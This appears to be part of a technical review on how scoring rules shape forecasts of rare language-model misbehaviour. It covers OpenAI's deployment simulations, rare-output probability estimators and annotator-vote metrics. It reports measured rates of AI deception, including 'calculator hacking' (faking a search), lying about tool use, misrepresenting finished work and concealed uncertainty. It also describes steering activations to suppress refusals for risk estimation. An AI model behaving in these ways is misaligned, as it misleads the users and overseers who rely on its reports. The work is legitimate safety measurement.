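| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The team mistyped GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This made the old rate look like a poor forecast of GPT-5.4's rate, which was 322.3. Correcting the number changed the average log score over all 20 categories from 7.8 per 100,000 replies in the simulation's favour to 3.2 against it. A score that lets one common category outweigh the rest is sensitive to mistakes in that category. The typing error would have mattered much less with the median multiplicative error.

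The other mistake had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse. The simulation still beat them after the correction, but Williams and colleagues say nobody should treat the result as confirmatory, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. They deserve credit for publishing all three versions. The forecasts of 6 March, the only ones made before the release, were not significantly better than either rival.

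### The miss on calculator hacking

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for information. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before that model's release. For GPT-5.4 the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a drop from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled.

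To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own conversations after the release. Because the model and the users' messages were the same, any difference from its real replies must come from the simulated environment or from chance. Such differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulated environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that differed from what ChatGPT uses, which they have since fixed.

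How bad the miss on calculator hacking looks depends on the score. The median multiplicative error would be the same whether that forecast was off by a factor of 2 or 2,000. The average error is 2.60 with calculator hacking and 1.65 without it. Calculator hacking worsened the log score more than any other category except fabricated facts, where the simulation was off by a factor of only 2.5.

### Four answers to the same question

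The best number to report also depends on which of these scores a team uses. Suppose a team thinks there is a 60% chance that a new model will misbehave once per 100,000 replies and a 40% chance that it will misbehave 100 times per 100,000. The team has to publish a single rate x between 1 and 100.

- The absolute log error is the logarithm of the multiplicative error. The best report is the median, which is 1.
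- The squared log error has its lowest expected value at the geometric mean, which is 100 to the power of 0.4, or 6.3.
- The average multiplicative error is 0.6x + 0.4 × (100/x). It is lowest when the two terms are equal, at x = √(40/0.6), or 8.2.
- The binomial log score is lowest at the mean, which is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 100, or 40.6.

The table gives the expected score for each report. The second and third columns use base-10 logarithms, so an error of 1 means the estimate is off by a factor of ten.

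| Report per 100,000 | Absolute log error | Squared log error | Average multiplicative error | Log score above the best possible, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 40.6 | 145 |
| 6.3 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 10.1 | 75 |
| 8.2 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 9.8 | 67 |
| 40.6 | 1.12 | 1.61 | 25.3 | 34 |

The median multiplicative error, which OpenAI used for its headline result, also favours the lowest report. If a team forecast 1 for many independent categories like this one, its median error would most likely be a perfect 1, even though about 40% of the categories would turn out 100 times worse than forecast.

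The best reports under the four scores differ more when the team is more uncertain. Suppose its belief forms a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The best report is then the median under the first three scores and the mean, which is higher, under the log score. If the median error is a factor of 1.5, as in OpenAI's headline, the mean is only about 20% above the median. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, the mean is 14 times the median. OpenAI's actual errors do not follow a bell curve with a median error of 1.5, because a 21-fold miss would then have a chance of about one in two million. The choice of score therefore matters little for most categories but a great deal for the few in which the simulation goes badly wrong.

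No score directly influenced the published forecasts, because each forecast is the share of bad replies found in the simulation. However, a developer that used the median or average multiplicative error to choose between versions of the simulation would tend to keep those that give low estimates when a serious problem is possible but unlikely.

### Which number a release decision needs

The mean is the right estimate of how much harm to expect. In the example, 10 million replies would contain 100 bad ones if the lower rate is right and 10,000 if the higher one is, so the expected number is 4,060. A report of 1 per 100,000 would lead a safety team to prepare for 100. Of the four scores, only the binomial log score rewards reporting the mean.

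OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the forecasts mainly as a check for worrying regressions, which would lead the company to investigate further. Suppose its limit is 50 per 100,000, and it would investigate any higher rate. All four reports in the example are below 50, although the team thinks there is a 40% chance that the true rate is 100. To decide whether to investigate, the company needs the probability that the rate will exceed the limit, or a high quantile of the rate, rather than a single best estimate from any score. If missing a regression is nine times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, the company should investigate whenever that probability is above 10%, which is the same as investigating whenever the 90% quantile is above the limit. In the example, that quantile is 100, so the company should investigate.

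The error bars in the study's charts cover only the chance variation in a sample. For calculator hacking, a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 from about 200,000 replies has a standard error of about 1, which would not have suggested a rate as high as 35.2. A more realistic range would be based on the method's past errors. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, three were wrong by a factor of more than 3, all of them too low.

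Reporting a rate as a compliance percentage can also hide such errors. In the system card, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with the harassment policy, which means about 47 violations per 100,000. It expected fewer in practice because other safeguards would also apply. The study later measured 63.4 per 100,000, about a third more than estimated, yet the resulting compliance rate of 99.9366% looks nearly identical to the estimate.

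A developer that wants rare, serious harms to count for more can keep the log score and multiply each category's score by a weight that reflects how harmful the category is. The best report is still the mean if the developer sets the weights before seeing the outcomes. Dividing each score by the actual rate, to make a twofold miss count equally in every category, would break this rule. In the example, the best report would fall from 40.6 to 1.7, because an outcome of 1 would carry 100 times the weight of an outcome of 100. Dividing by the previous model's rate keeps the mean as the best report, because that rate is known in advance. On the GPT-5.4 data, those weights still favour repeating the old rates, but only because of calculator hacking.

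The forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which introduced the work to other safety researchers, argues that safety evaluations should be forecasts "with post-release scorecards". That would improve on tests that nobody can check against later events. But a scorecard's usefulness depends on its scoring rule, so developers should state the rule along with the forecasts.

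OpenAI has kept using the method but is more cautious about the exact rates. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the method "still experimental" and warns that the estimates sometimes have significant biases. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a comparison instead of a rate. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is more robust than a rate because flaws in the simulation that affect both models by the same factor cancel out, but it doesn't show how many incidents to expect.

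Coding tasks are harder to simulate than chats because a model's actions can change files or contact other systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model generate realistic tool responses. When that model had access to the original conversation, the code and records of past tool calls, a GPT-5.4-based judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, the rate was 11.6%.

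### Forecasts from public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay its users' private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether outsiders could make similar forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Volunteers had these conversations with older ChatGPT models between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for free access. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies in about 100,000 of them, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in 19 categories with the rates in real use.

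The forecasts were rough but informative. About 95% of the forecast rates were within a factor of 11 of the real ones. For the three models in the main study, Williams and colleagues report an average multiplicative error of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations, and the recent data also had a clearly better log score. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

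Sheahan and Carroll scored the forecast rates with binomial log score regret, which is the forecast's log score minus the score of a forecaster who knew the observed rate. The difference is the part of the penalty that a better forecast could have avoided. They chose this measure because it allows for sampling noise when events are rare. For example, an event with a rate of 3 per 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations, and a much rarer one will probably not appear at all.

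Forecasts based on WildChat were least accurate in six categories related to tool use and longer tasks, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. Multiplicative errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others, and regret was significantly higher. The higher regret alone would be weak evidence, because four of the six were the most common categories for GPT-5.4, and the log score gives common categories more weight. The multiplicative errors don't depend on that weighting, so the two measures together are convincing evidence that old chats are a poor guide to how models behave as agents.

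Outsiders also cannot see a model's private reasoning, which the grader used to judge whether a model had deceived someone. Without it, the average multiplicative error on the misalignment categories rose from 3.6 to 4.0. In one of those categories, concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, since a grader can hardly tell that a model is hiding doubts without seeing its reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies, using 10,000 WildChat prompts and asking GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Their ranking agreed with that of Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, on 53 of 55 pairs of models. They caution that both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary failures, such as made-up facts, rather than the serious misbehaviour Petri is meant to find. An overall rate has the same weakness as the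 average log score, because it depends mainly on common behaviour and the most dangerous behaviour is usually rare.

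## Model outputs too rare to observe by sampling

OpenAI was able to check its forecasts by counting misbehaviour in several hundred thousand real replies. Counting stops working for rarer harms, which can still matter. A harmful output with a chance of 1 in 10 million would appear about 100 times in a billion replies, yet a tester who samples a million replies has a 90% chance of seeing none. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that direct sampling, including OpenAI's deployment simulation, loses resolution as events become rarer.

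A proper score does not solve this problem. Suppose the true chance is 1 in 10 million, and two forecasters disagree about it. The table gives each forecaster's total log score over a million replies.

| Forecast | No harmful reply (90% of tests) | One harmful reply (9%) | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 16.2 | 1.71 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 20.7 | 2.07 |

The honest forecast has the better average score, as a proper scoring rule guarantees. But an evaluator who runs only one test has a 90% chance of preferring the forecaster who understated the risk a hundredfold, and whenever that happens, a forecast of 0 would score even better. The evaluator would need about 30 million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing even one harmful reply.

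The alternative is to score an estimate against the probability itself, which requires a setting where someone knows that probability.

### Small models with known probabilities

Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center, created such a setting in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used three small language models and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or Python code fragments. The models always output their most probable token. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make a model output a particular token.

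"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities. It then selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model. A token with a probability of 1 in 10 million has less than a 1% chance of appearing even once in that many direct samples.

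Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the rare token more common, then corrects for the alteration. An input that triggers the token and is 1,000 times as likely under the altered distribution as under the original counts as 1/1,000 of an occurrence. The simpler method changes the odds of each input token separately, favouring those that make the rare token more likely. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that have an effect only in combination. Both methods return an estimate of 0 if they find no input that triggers the rare token.

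The other two methods need no such input. They run the model on ordinary inputs, record its activations (the numbers inside the network) just before it chooses a token, and extrapolate from them. A simple baseline assumes that the gap in score between the leading token and the target follows a bell curve. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the target. QLD's estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

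The table shows the results for the largest model, which has four layers. The last column expresses the squared log error as the factor by which the estimates were typically wrong.

| Method | Itakura–Saito loss | Squared log error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.62 | 6.98 | 14× |
| Bell curve | 2.48 | 6.33 | 12× |
| QLD | 2.16 | 4.98 | 9× |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.92 | 4.04 | 7× |
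| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.48 | 2.81 | 5× |

The two scores rank the methods in the same order here, partly because Wu and Hilton applied a correction to every estimate before scoring it.

### How common scores treat a tenfold error

Write p for the true probability and r for the estimate. The Itakura–Saito loss, which engineers first used for speech signals, is

p/r − ln(p/r) − 1.

Wu and Hilton chose it because it is proper and depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, so the most common tokens do not dominate the average. They also reported the squared difference between the logarithms of p and r, which is not proper. The table compares both with squared error and the log score for a true probability of 1 in 10 million. For the log score, it shows the excess per reply over the best possible value, and for the squared log error, it uses base-10 logarithms.

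| Score | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 8.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Log score | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | Infinite |
| Squared log error | 1 | 1 | Infinite |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 1.40 | 6.70 | Infinite |

Squared error penalizes a tenfold overestimate of a tiny probability 100 times as much as a tenfold underestimate, and it penalizes an estimate of 0 only slightly more than the tenfold underestimate. The Itakura–Saito loss penalizes the underestimate almost five times as much as the overestimate, and the log score penalizes the overestimate more, by the same ratio. The log score is known for punishing understated risks because of how it treats estimates at or very near 0, but for ordinary errors in a tiny probability it penalizes overestimates more. This also applies to the binomial log score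 in OpenAI's study.

The scoring rule determines which single probability an uncertain estimator should report. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true probability is 1 in 100 million and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100,000. The mean is about 1 in a million. Squared error, the log score and the Itakura–Saito loss all make the mean the best report, although they treat errors very differently. Squared log error favours the geometric mean, here 1 in 50 million. Someone planning for a billion replies would expect 1,009 harmful ones using the mean and 20 using the geometric mean.

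### A score that survives an estimate of zero

Importance sampling often gives an estimate of 0, which makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate r with ar^c + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss separately for each method and kind of input. They left out the token being scored when fitting these constants, so its true probability didn't influence its own correction. The constant b raises zeros to a small positive number, while a and c also correct for consistent over- or underestimation.

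Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that this correction requires the true probabilities of similar tokens, which a developer facing a real rare harm would not have. They propose the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, which scores uncorrected estimates. It adds up

|t − p| × (t + ε)^(−α)

over every value t between the estimate and the truth. This is the sum over decision thresholds from the section on medical models, with a weight of (t + ε)^(−α) at threshold t.

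The setting α controls how quickly the weight grows as the probability approaches zero, and so how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. With no shift (ε = 0), the loss is half the squared error at α = 0, the excess log score at α = 1 for tiny probabilities, and the Itakura–Saito loss at α = 2. At α = 1.5, an estimate m times too high gets the same loss as one m times too low. Underestimates get the larger loss only when α is above 1.5. At α = 3, the loss for a tenfold underestimate is 100 times the loss for a tenfold overestimate.

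The shift ε keeps the loss finite at an estimate of 0, in effect by treating 0 as an estimate of about ε. Parulekar and Liu used a shift of 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ at α = 2, so an estimate of 0 for a token with a 1-in-10-million probability gives a loss of about 300,000. A shift ten times smaller would make that loss ten times as large.

Without a further adjustment, common tokens would dominate the average at α = 1.5. For a given multiplicative error, the unshifted loss grows in proportion to p^(2−α), so a token with probability 1 in 100,000 would count 100 times as much as one with probability 1 in a billion. Parulekar and Liu cancel this by multiplying each token's loss by p^(α−2). At α = 1.5, the result for an error of a factor m in either direction is

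2√m + 2/√m − 4,

which is 2.96 for a tenfold error however rare the token is. The third setting, γ, deliberately tilts the average towards the rarest tokens by dividing each loss by p^γ as well.

### The ranking depends on the cost of underestimating

Parulekar and Liu used the loss to compare the earlier methods with their own, GA-AMLS, which also works on activations. It starts with 2,000 activations and ranks them by how close each comes to producing the target token. It keeps the best 40%, copies them to get back to 2,000, randomly changes the copies without letting any fall below the new cutoff, and repeats. The product of the fractions kept in each round estimates the token's probability. A 1-in-10-million token takes about 18 rounds, because 0.4^18 is roughly that small.

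They tested the methods on the same models, kinds of input and range of probabilities as Wu and Hilton, with γ = 0. The table shows the average loss, with the better of the two importance sampling methods in each row.

| Setting | Layers in model | Importance sampling | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 | 1 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| α = 1.5 | 2 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| α = 1.5 | 4 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
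| α = 2 | 1 | 84,000 | 8 | 670 |
| α = 2 | 2 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| α = 2 | 4 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS does better than QLD on two models and about equally well on the third when the loss treats overestimates and underestimates alike. QLD does better on all three when the loss penalizes underestimates more. These results differ because QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, while GA-AMLS's estimates are centred closer to the truth but vary more, and some are far too low.

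In a made-up comparison, one method always guesses 100 times too high, while another is exactly right nine times out of ten and guesses 100 times too low the other time. At α = 1.5, the average losses are 16.2 for the first and 1.6 for the second. At α = 2, they are 3.6 and 9.4, so the first method scores better even though it is never right.

Importance sampling went from best in Wu and Hilton's study to worst in Parulekar and Liu's. Parulekar and Liu scored its zero estimates almost as zeros, whereas the earlier correction had replaced them with small positive numbers. They also fixed a bug in the public QLD code, which improved QLD's results. How an evaluator handles zeros can therefore change the ranking as much as α does. The comparison between QLD and GA-AMLS depends less on this choice and largely held when Parulekar and Liu varied the shift over four orders of magnitude.

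The probabilities treated as true are also noisy. A 1-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured probability has a standard error of almost 50%. When Parulekar and Liu removed tokens with fewer than 20 appearances, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD at α = 1.5, especially on the two-layer model. GA-AMLS did better on every model for tokens that appeared between 50 and 200 times, but QLD did better on the two larger models for tokens that appeared at least 2,000 times. GA-AMLS also takes several hundred times as long as QLD for each token.

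### Can the evaluator pick the winner?

One objection to a score with three adjustable settings is that an evaluator can tune it until their preferred method wins. This concern applies to Parulekar and Liu's results because they proposed both the score and one of the competing methods, and their method wins at α = 1.5 but not at α = 2.

Using a fixed score would still involve a choice about how heavily to penalize underestimates. The same reversal appeared under the two older scores, with GA-AMLS ahead on squared log error and QLD ahead on the Itakura–Saito loss. A researcher who picks one of them also makes that choice, but readers may not notice. With an explicit α, they can ask why the researcher chose that value.

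The better safeguard is to set α before seeing any results, based on how harmful each kind of error is. In Parulekar and Liu's method, the evaluator picks the smallest error that matters, such as a factor of ten, and decides how much worse it is to underestimate by that factor than to overestimate by it. These two choices determine α. For example, if a tenfold underestimate is nine times as bad, α is about 2.2. If people can't agree on how harmful the errors are, the evaluator can report the ranking over a range of α, which also shows where it changes.

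A more serious problem is that the weight that cancels scale depends on the true probability. Parulekar and Liu point out that the weight does not depend on the estimate, so an estimator that knows every true probability still does best by reporting it. But if the estimator is unsure of the true probability p, the weight w moves its best report from the mean, E[p], to E[wp]/E[w]. Dividing OpenAI's scores by the actual rates would also move the best report away from the mean.

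The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the true probability has a 90% chance of being 1 in 100 million and a 10% chance of being 1 in 100,000, with a mean of 1.0 per million. It shows the four settings that Parulekar and Liu tested, each for a different use.

| Suggested use | α | γ | Cost of a tenfold underestimate relative to a tenfold overestimate | Best report, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
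| Neutral comparison of methods | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Product safety oversight | 2 | 0 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Stress test of the rarest events | 2 | 1 | 4.8 | 0.011 |
| Catastrophic-risk audit | 4 | 2 | 1,750 | 1.0 |

The setting intended to focus attention on the rarest events rewards a report 90 times lower than the mean, and the neutral setting has the same fault to a lesser degree. The weight is constant, and the mean remains the best report, only when γ = α − 2. The Itakura–Saito loss (α = 2, γ = 0) is the only member of the family that treats all levels of rarity alike and keeps the mean as the best report. A developer who tunes estimators should use it or another setting with γ = α − 2. For a final comparison of finished estimators, the remaining settings are defensible as descriptions of error, but they will still favour an estimator that underestimates when its uncertainty is high.

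Where the weight is constant, the best report is the mean at every α, so a high α does not make a cautious estimate the best report. The value of α only determines how much an estimator loses by reporting above or below the mean. A safety team that wants a cautious figure still has to ask for a high quantile.

### Forecasting the worst query in a large deployment

Studies of larger models and more realistic harms have mostly measured errors on a logarithmic scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, estimated how dangerous the worst query in a large deployment would be, using a much smaller test. For each query, they measured an elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds with a particular harmful output, such as a sentence explaining how to make chlorine gas. They could calculate this from the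 model's token probabilities without waiting for the output to appear.

Their method applies the transformation −ln(−ln p) to the probabilities of the ten riskiest queries in the test. The transformed values of the riskiest queries grow roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so extending the line gives a forecast for a larger deployment. They compared it with a baseline that fits a bell curve to the transformed values of all the queries. In the main test, both methods used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

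Jones and colleagues reported the average absolute error to capture misses on large probabilities, and the average absolute error in base-10 logarithms to capture misses on small ones. On the worst-query forecasts, the average absolute errors were all below 0.02, but an error that small can still be many times larger than a tiny probability. The log errors were 1.7 for the tail method and 2.4 for the baseline, which correspond to typical misses by factors of about 50 and 250. The tail method was within a factor of ten 72% of the time.

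The choice mattered even more for forecasts of the share of queries that would exceed a given level of risk. The two methods had log errors of 0.8 and 3.7, or factors of about 6 and 4,500. Both were nearly perfect in absolute terms, because the true shares and the forecasts were all below 1 in 100. When real replies were sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead, the worst-query probabilities were large enough for both measures to be informative, at 0.17 each.

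Log error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, so Jones and colleagues also counted how often each method underestimated the risk, which they considered the more dangerous mistake. The tail method did so in 34% of cases and the baseline in 72%. They call both methods biased, reasoning that an unbiased method should underestimate half the time. That test suits a forecast of the median, which minimises expected absolute log error, but not a forecast of the mean. In the earlier example, the mean, 1 in a million, is too high 90% of the time. The 34% figure is therefore not a fault if the developer wants to know the expected harm.

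### When the reference is itself a sample

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model would give a harmful reply if asked the same query repeatedly. The method shifts the model's internal activations to make refusals less likely, samples replies from this unsafe version, and reweights each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. For five small open-weight models and 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 of these replies per request generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary ones.

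The main measure was the average log-ratio between an estimate and a reference value obtained from 10,000 ordinary replies. Three features of the comparison affect what readers can conclude from it.

- **Noise in the reference.** A reference of 1 in 1,000 rests on ten harmful replies, so the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000.
- **Excluded queries.** Angell and colleagues left out every query whose reference was 0, because the log-ratio would be infinite. For the model Olmo-3-7B, only 18% of the queries had produced any harmful reply in 10,000 attempts.
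- **A floor for estimates.** They raised every estimate below 1 in a million to that value. If 500 ordinary samples contain no harmful reply and the reference is 1 in 1,000, the floor turns the zero into an error of exactly a factor of 1,000. A lower floor would have made ordinary sampling look worse, and a higher one would have made it look better.

Leaving out the zeros also creates a small version of the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose a query has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a harmful reply. About 90% of the time, the reference sample contains no harmful replies, and the query is excluded. In the other 10%, the reference is at least 1 in 10,000, so a perfect estimate looks at least ten times too low. An estimator that overestimates the risk would therefore score better than an accurate one on the queries that remain.

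To check how strongly to alter the model, Angell and colleagues switched to mean squared error. The setting their automatic search had chosen had the lowest error for every model. But the most dangerous queries dominate that measure. Estimating a 10% risk as 11% adds 10,000 times as much to the total as estimating a 1-in-10,000 risk as 0. The check therefore supports the chosen setting mainly for queries that ordinary sampling could already handle.

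Errors of this size may matter less than the choice of queries. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. One rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply from about 1 in a million to 19%. An estimate that scored perfectly on the original wording would have been a poor guide to how the model responds to users who word the question differently.

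Most of these estimates require access to the model's internals, so nobody outside the developer can compute them for current commercial models. Eshra and colleagues use only prompts and replies. Their method raises a severity cutoff in stages, much as GA-AMLS does. They estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long replies, using as few as 200 queries per estimate. They drew the prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary. They warn that the results are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

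## Harm as judged by people: annotators and expert panels

Researchers could score estimates of rare model outputs against the truth because they had run small models billions of times. Most harms have no such reference. Annotators decide whether a message is abusive, reviewers decide whether an incident happened, and experts estimate risks that nobody can count. The risk estimate that scores best then depends on both the scoring rule and how people's judgements are converted into an outcome.

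### Scoring a forecast against annotators' votes

Suppose a system has to predict what share of five annotators will flag a text as harmful, and each annotator has a 10% chance of flagging it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody flags it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the median share is 0, which is the best prediction under absolute distance. The mean share is 10%, which is the best prediction under squared error and under cross-entropy (the log score with the share of votes in place of a yes-or-no outcome).

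| Predicted share | Expected absolute distance | Expected squared error | Expected cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | 0.028 | Infinite |
| 10% | 0.118 | 0.018 | 0.325 |
| 20% | 0.136 | 0.028 | 0.362 |

Under absolute distance, the best prediction changes in steps. With five annotators, it is 0 if each has less than a 12.9% chance of flagging the text, and 20% if the chance is between 12.9% and 31.4%. Adding annotators makes the steps smaller. With 50, the best prediction is 0 only if the chance is below 1.4%, but few projects can pay 50 people to read each text.

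Researchers who study disagreement have moved towards absolute distances. In the Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) competitions, teams predict how people will label texts, including how they will disagree. The 2023 edition covered hate speech, misogyny and offensive language, and used cross-entropy and F1. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) report in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* that the next edition dropped both. They cite a finding by Rizzi and colleagues that cross-entropy has counterintuitive properties and that Manhattan distance suits yes-or-no labels better. Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and observed shares for each label.

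Cross-entropy can score a wrong prediction on one text better than an exactly correct prediction on another. If the annotators split evenly, an exactly correct prediction scores 0.69 (lower is better), while a prediction of 40% for a text that nobody flagged scores 0.51. Subtracting the score that an exactly correct prediction would get on the same text fixes this without changing the best report. The result is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) uses to compare predicted and actual votes. LeWiDi's switch to Manhattan distance, however, did change the best report.

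The 2025 competition had four datasets, on irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference (whether one statement follows from another). None concerns harm, but the measures would apply to harm labels in the same way.

| What teams predicted | Datasets | Measure | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators choosing each label | Irony, inference | Manhattan distance | Median share |
| Distribution of ratings on a scale | Sarcasm, paraphrases | Wasserstein distance | Median share above each point on the scale |
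| Each annotator's label | Irony, inference | Error rate | Most likely label |
| Each annotator's rating | Sarcasm, paraphrases | Absolute distance, relative to the length of the scale | Median rating |

The irony results show how much information the error rate can fail to capture. When teams predicted individual annotators' labels, a baseline that always gave the most frequent label tied for second place with an error rate of 0.316. Only the winner, at 0.289, did significantly better. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators made the task hard. The error rate probably contributed too. The rarer label received about 32% of the votes on an average text, so for many pairs of annotator and text the best answer was the common label. A system that could tell a 5% chance of the rarer label from a 45% chance would get no credit, because it would give the common label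 in both cases. When teams instead predicted each label's share of the votes on the same dataset, seven entries ranked above the baseline. One of them, DeMeVa, tied for sixth place on shares but had tied with the baseline on individual labels.

A team can also train on the competition's measure. *PromotionGo at LeWiDi-2025* (Huang, Abeynayake and Cui, 2025) describes a multilingual model trained on absolute error that tied for first place on irony shares. In the paper's comparison, training on absolute error gave a Manhattan distance 0.034 lower than training on cross-entropy. Training on KL divergence did much worse than training on cross-entropy, even though the two differ only by a constant that the model cannot affect. That gap must come from chance or from some detail of the training, and part of the 0.034 difference could too.

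Huang and colleagues note that they did not test absolute error on other measures. The distortion may be small for irony, where the rarer label is fairly common. But for a harm that each annotator flags 5% of the time, a model trained on absolute error would learn to answer 0.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* and some other papers still use measures that favour the mean. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports both Manhattan distance and a "soft" Brier score, the squared difference between predicted and observed shares, on datasets that include abuse and hate speech. Reporting both shows readers whether a model has improved on one measure by doing worse on the other.

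*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studies tweets whose arguments leave a premise unstated. It warns that a model can do well on contested texts by predicting about 50% for everything, since the votes on those texts are close to 50%. Selecting texts by how their annotators voted recreates the forecaster's dilemma. When harms are rare, a model can instead predict 0 for everything and score very well on the many texts that nobody flagged. The paper therefore also measures whether a model is most uncertain about the texts on which people disagree most.

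### Majority votes change the question

Many datasets replace the annotators' votes with a single label. Researchers usually take the majority vote, while a cautious moderator might act if any annotator objects. The table shows how often each rule would label a text harmful, with five independent annotators.

| Chance that each annotator flags the text | At least one flags it | At least three flag it |
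|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.6% | 0.008% |
| 10% | 41% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 83% | 16% |

For the text in the second row, the best report is 0.9% under a proper score on majority labels and 41% under a proper score on the cautious rule. Both are honest forecasts, but of different events. If one person in ten finds a message threatening, 0.9% is a poor guide to how many recipients it will frighten.

Majority labels also distort measures of calibration. Suppose 60% of people consider each text in a group harmful, and enough people label each text that the majority label is always "harmful". A model that estimates 60% for each text then appears underconfident by 40 percentage points, although it matches human opinion exactly. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) makes this criticism of majority-vote measures in general. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error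 (SMECE)* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the standard calibration error is invalid when people inherently disagree. It notes that the Brier score is still proper with fractional labels.

Training on the full distribution of votes seems to have few drawbacks. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* found that it kept ordinary accuracy and made models' uncertainty follow annotators' disagreement more closely than training on majority labels did. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), majority-vote training did substantially worse on proper scores. Part of the advantage of training on vote shares comes from the choice of reference, because the model is scored on the same quantity it was trained to predict. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation* tries to avoid this circularity by adding measures that no model was trained on, including a Brier score against the vote shares. But the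 Brier score and the training loss both favour the mean vote share, so that score is only a partly independent check.

### Severity scales with many zeros

Annotators often rate how severe a harm is instead of voting yes or no. Suppose the scale runs from 0 (harmless) to 4 (extreme), and each of five annotators independently gives a text a 0 with 80% probability, a 1 with 8%, and a 2, 3 or 4 with 4% each. The expected rating is 0.44.

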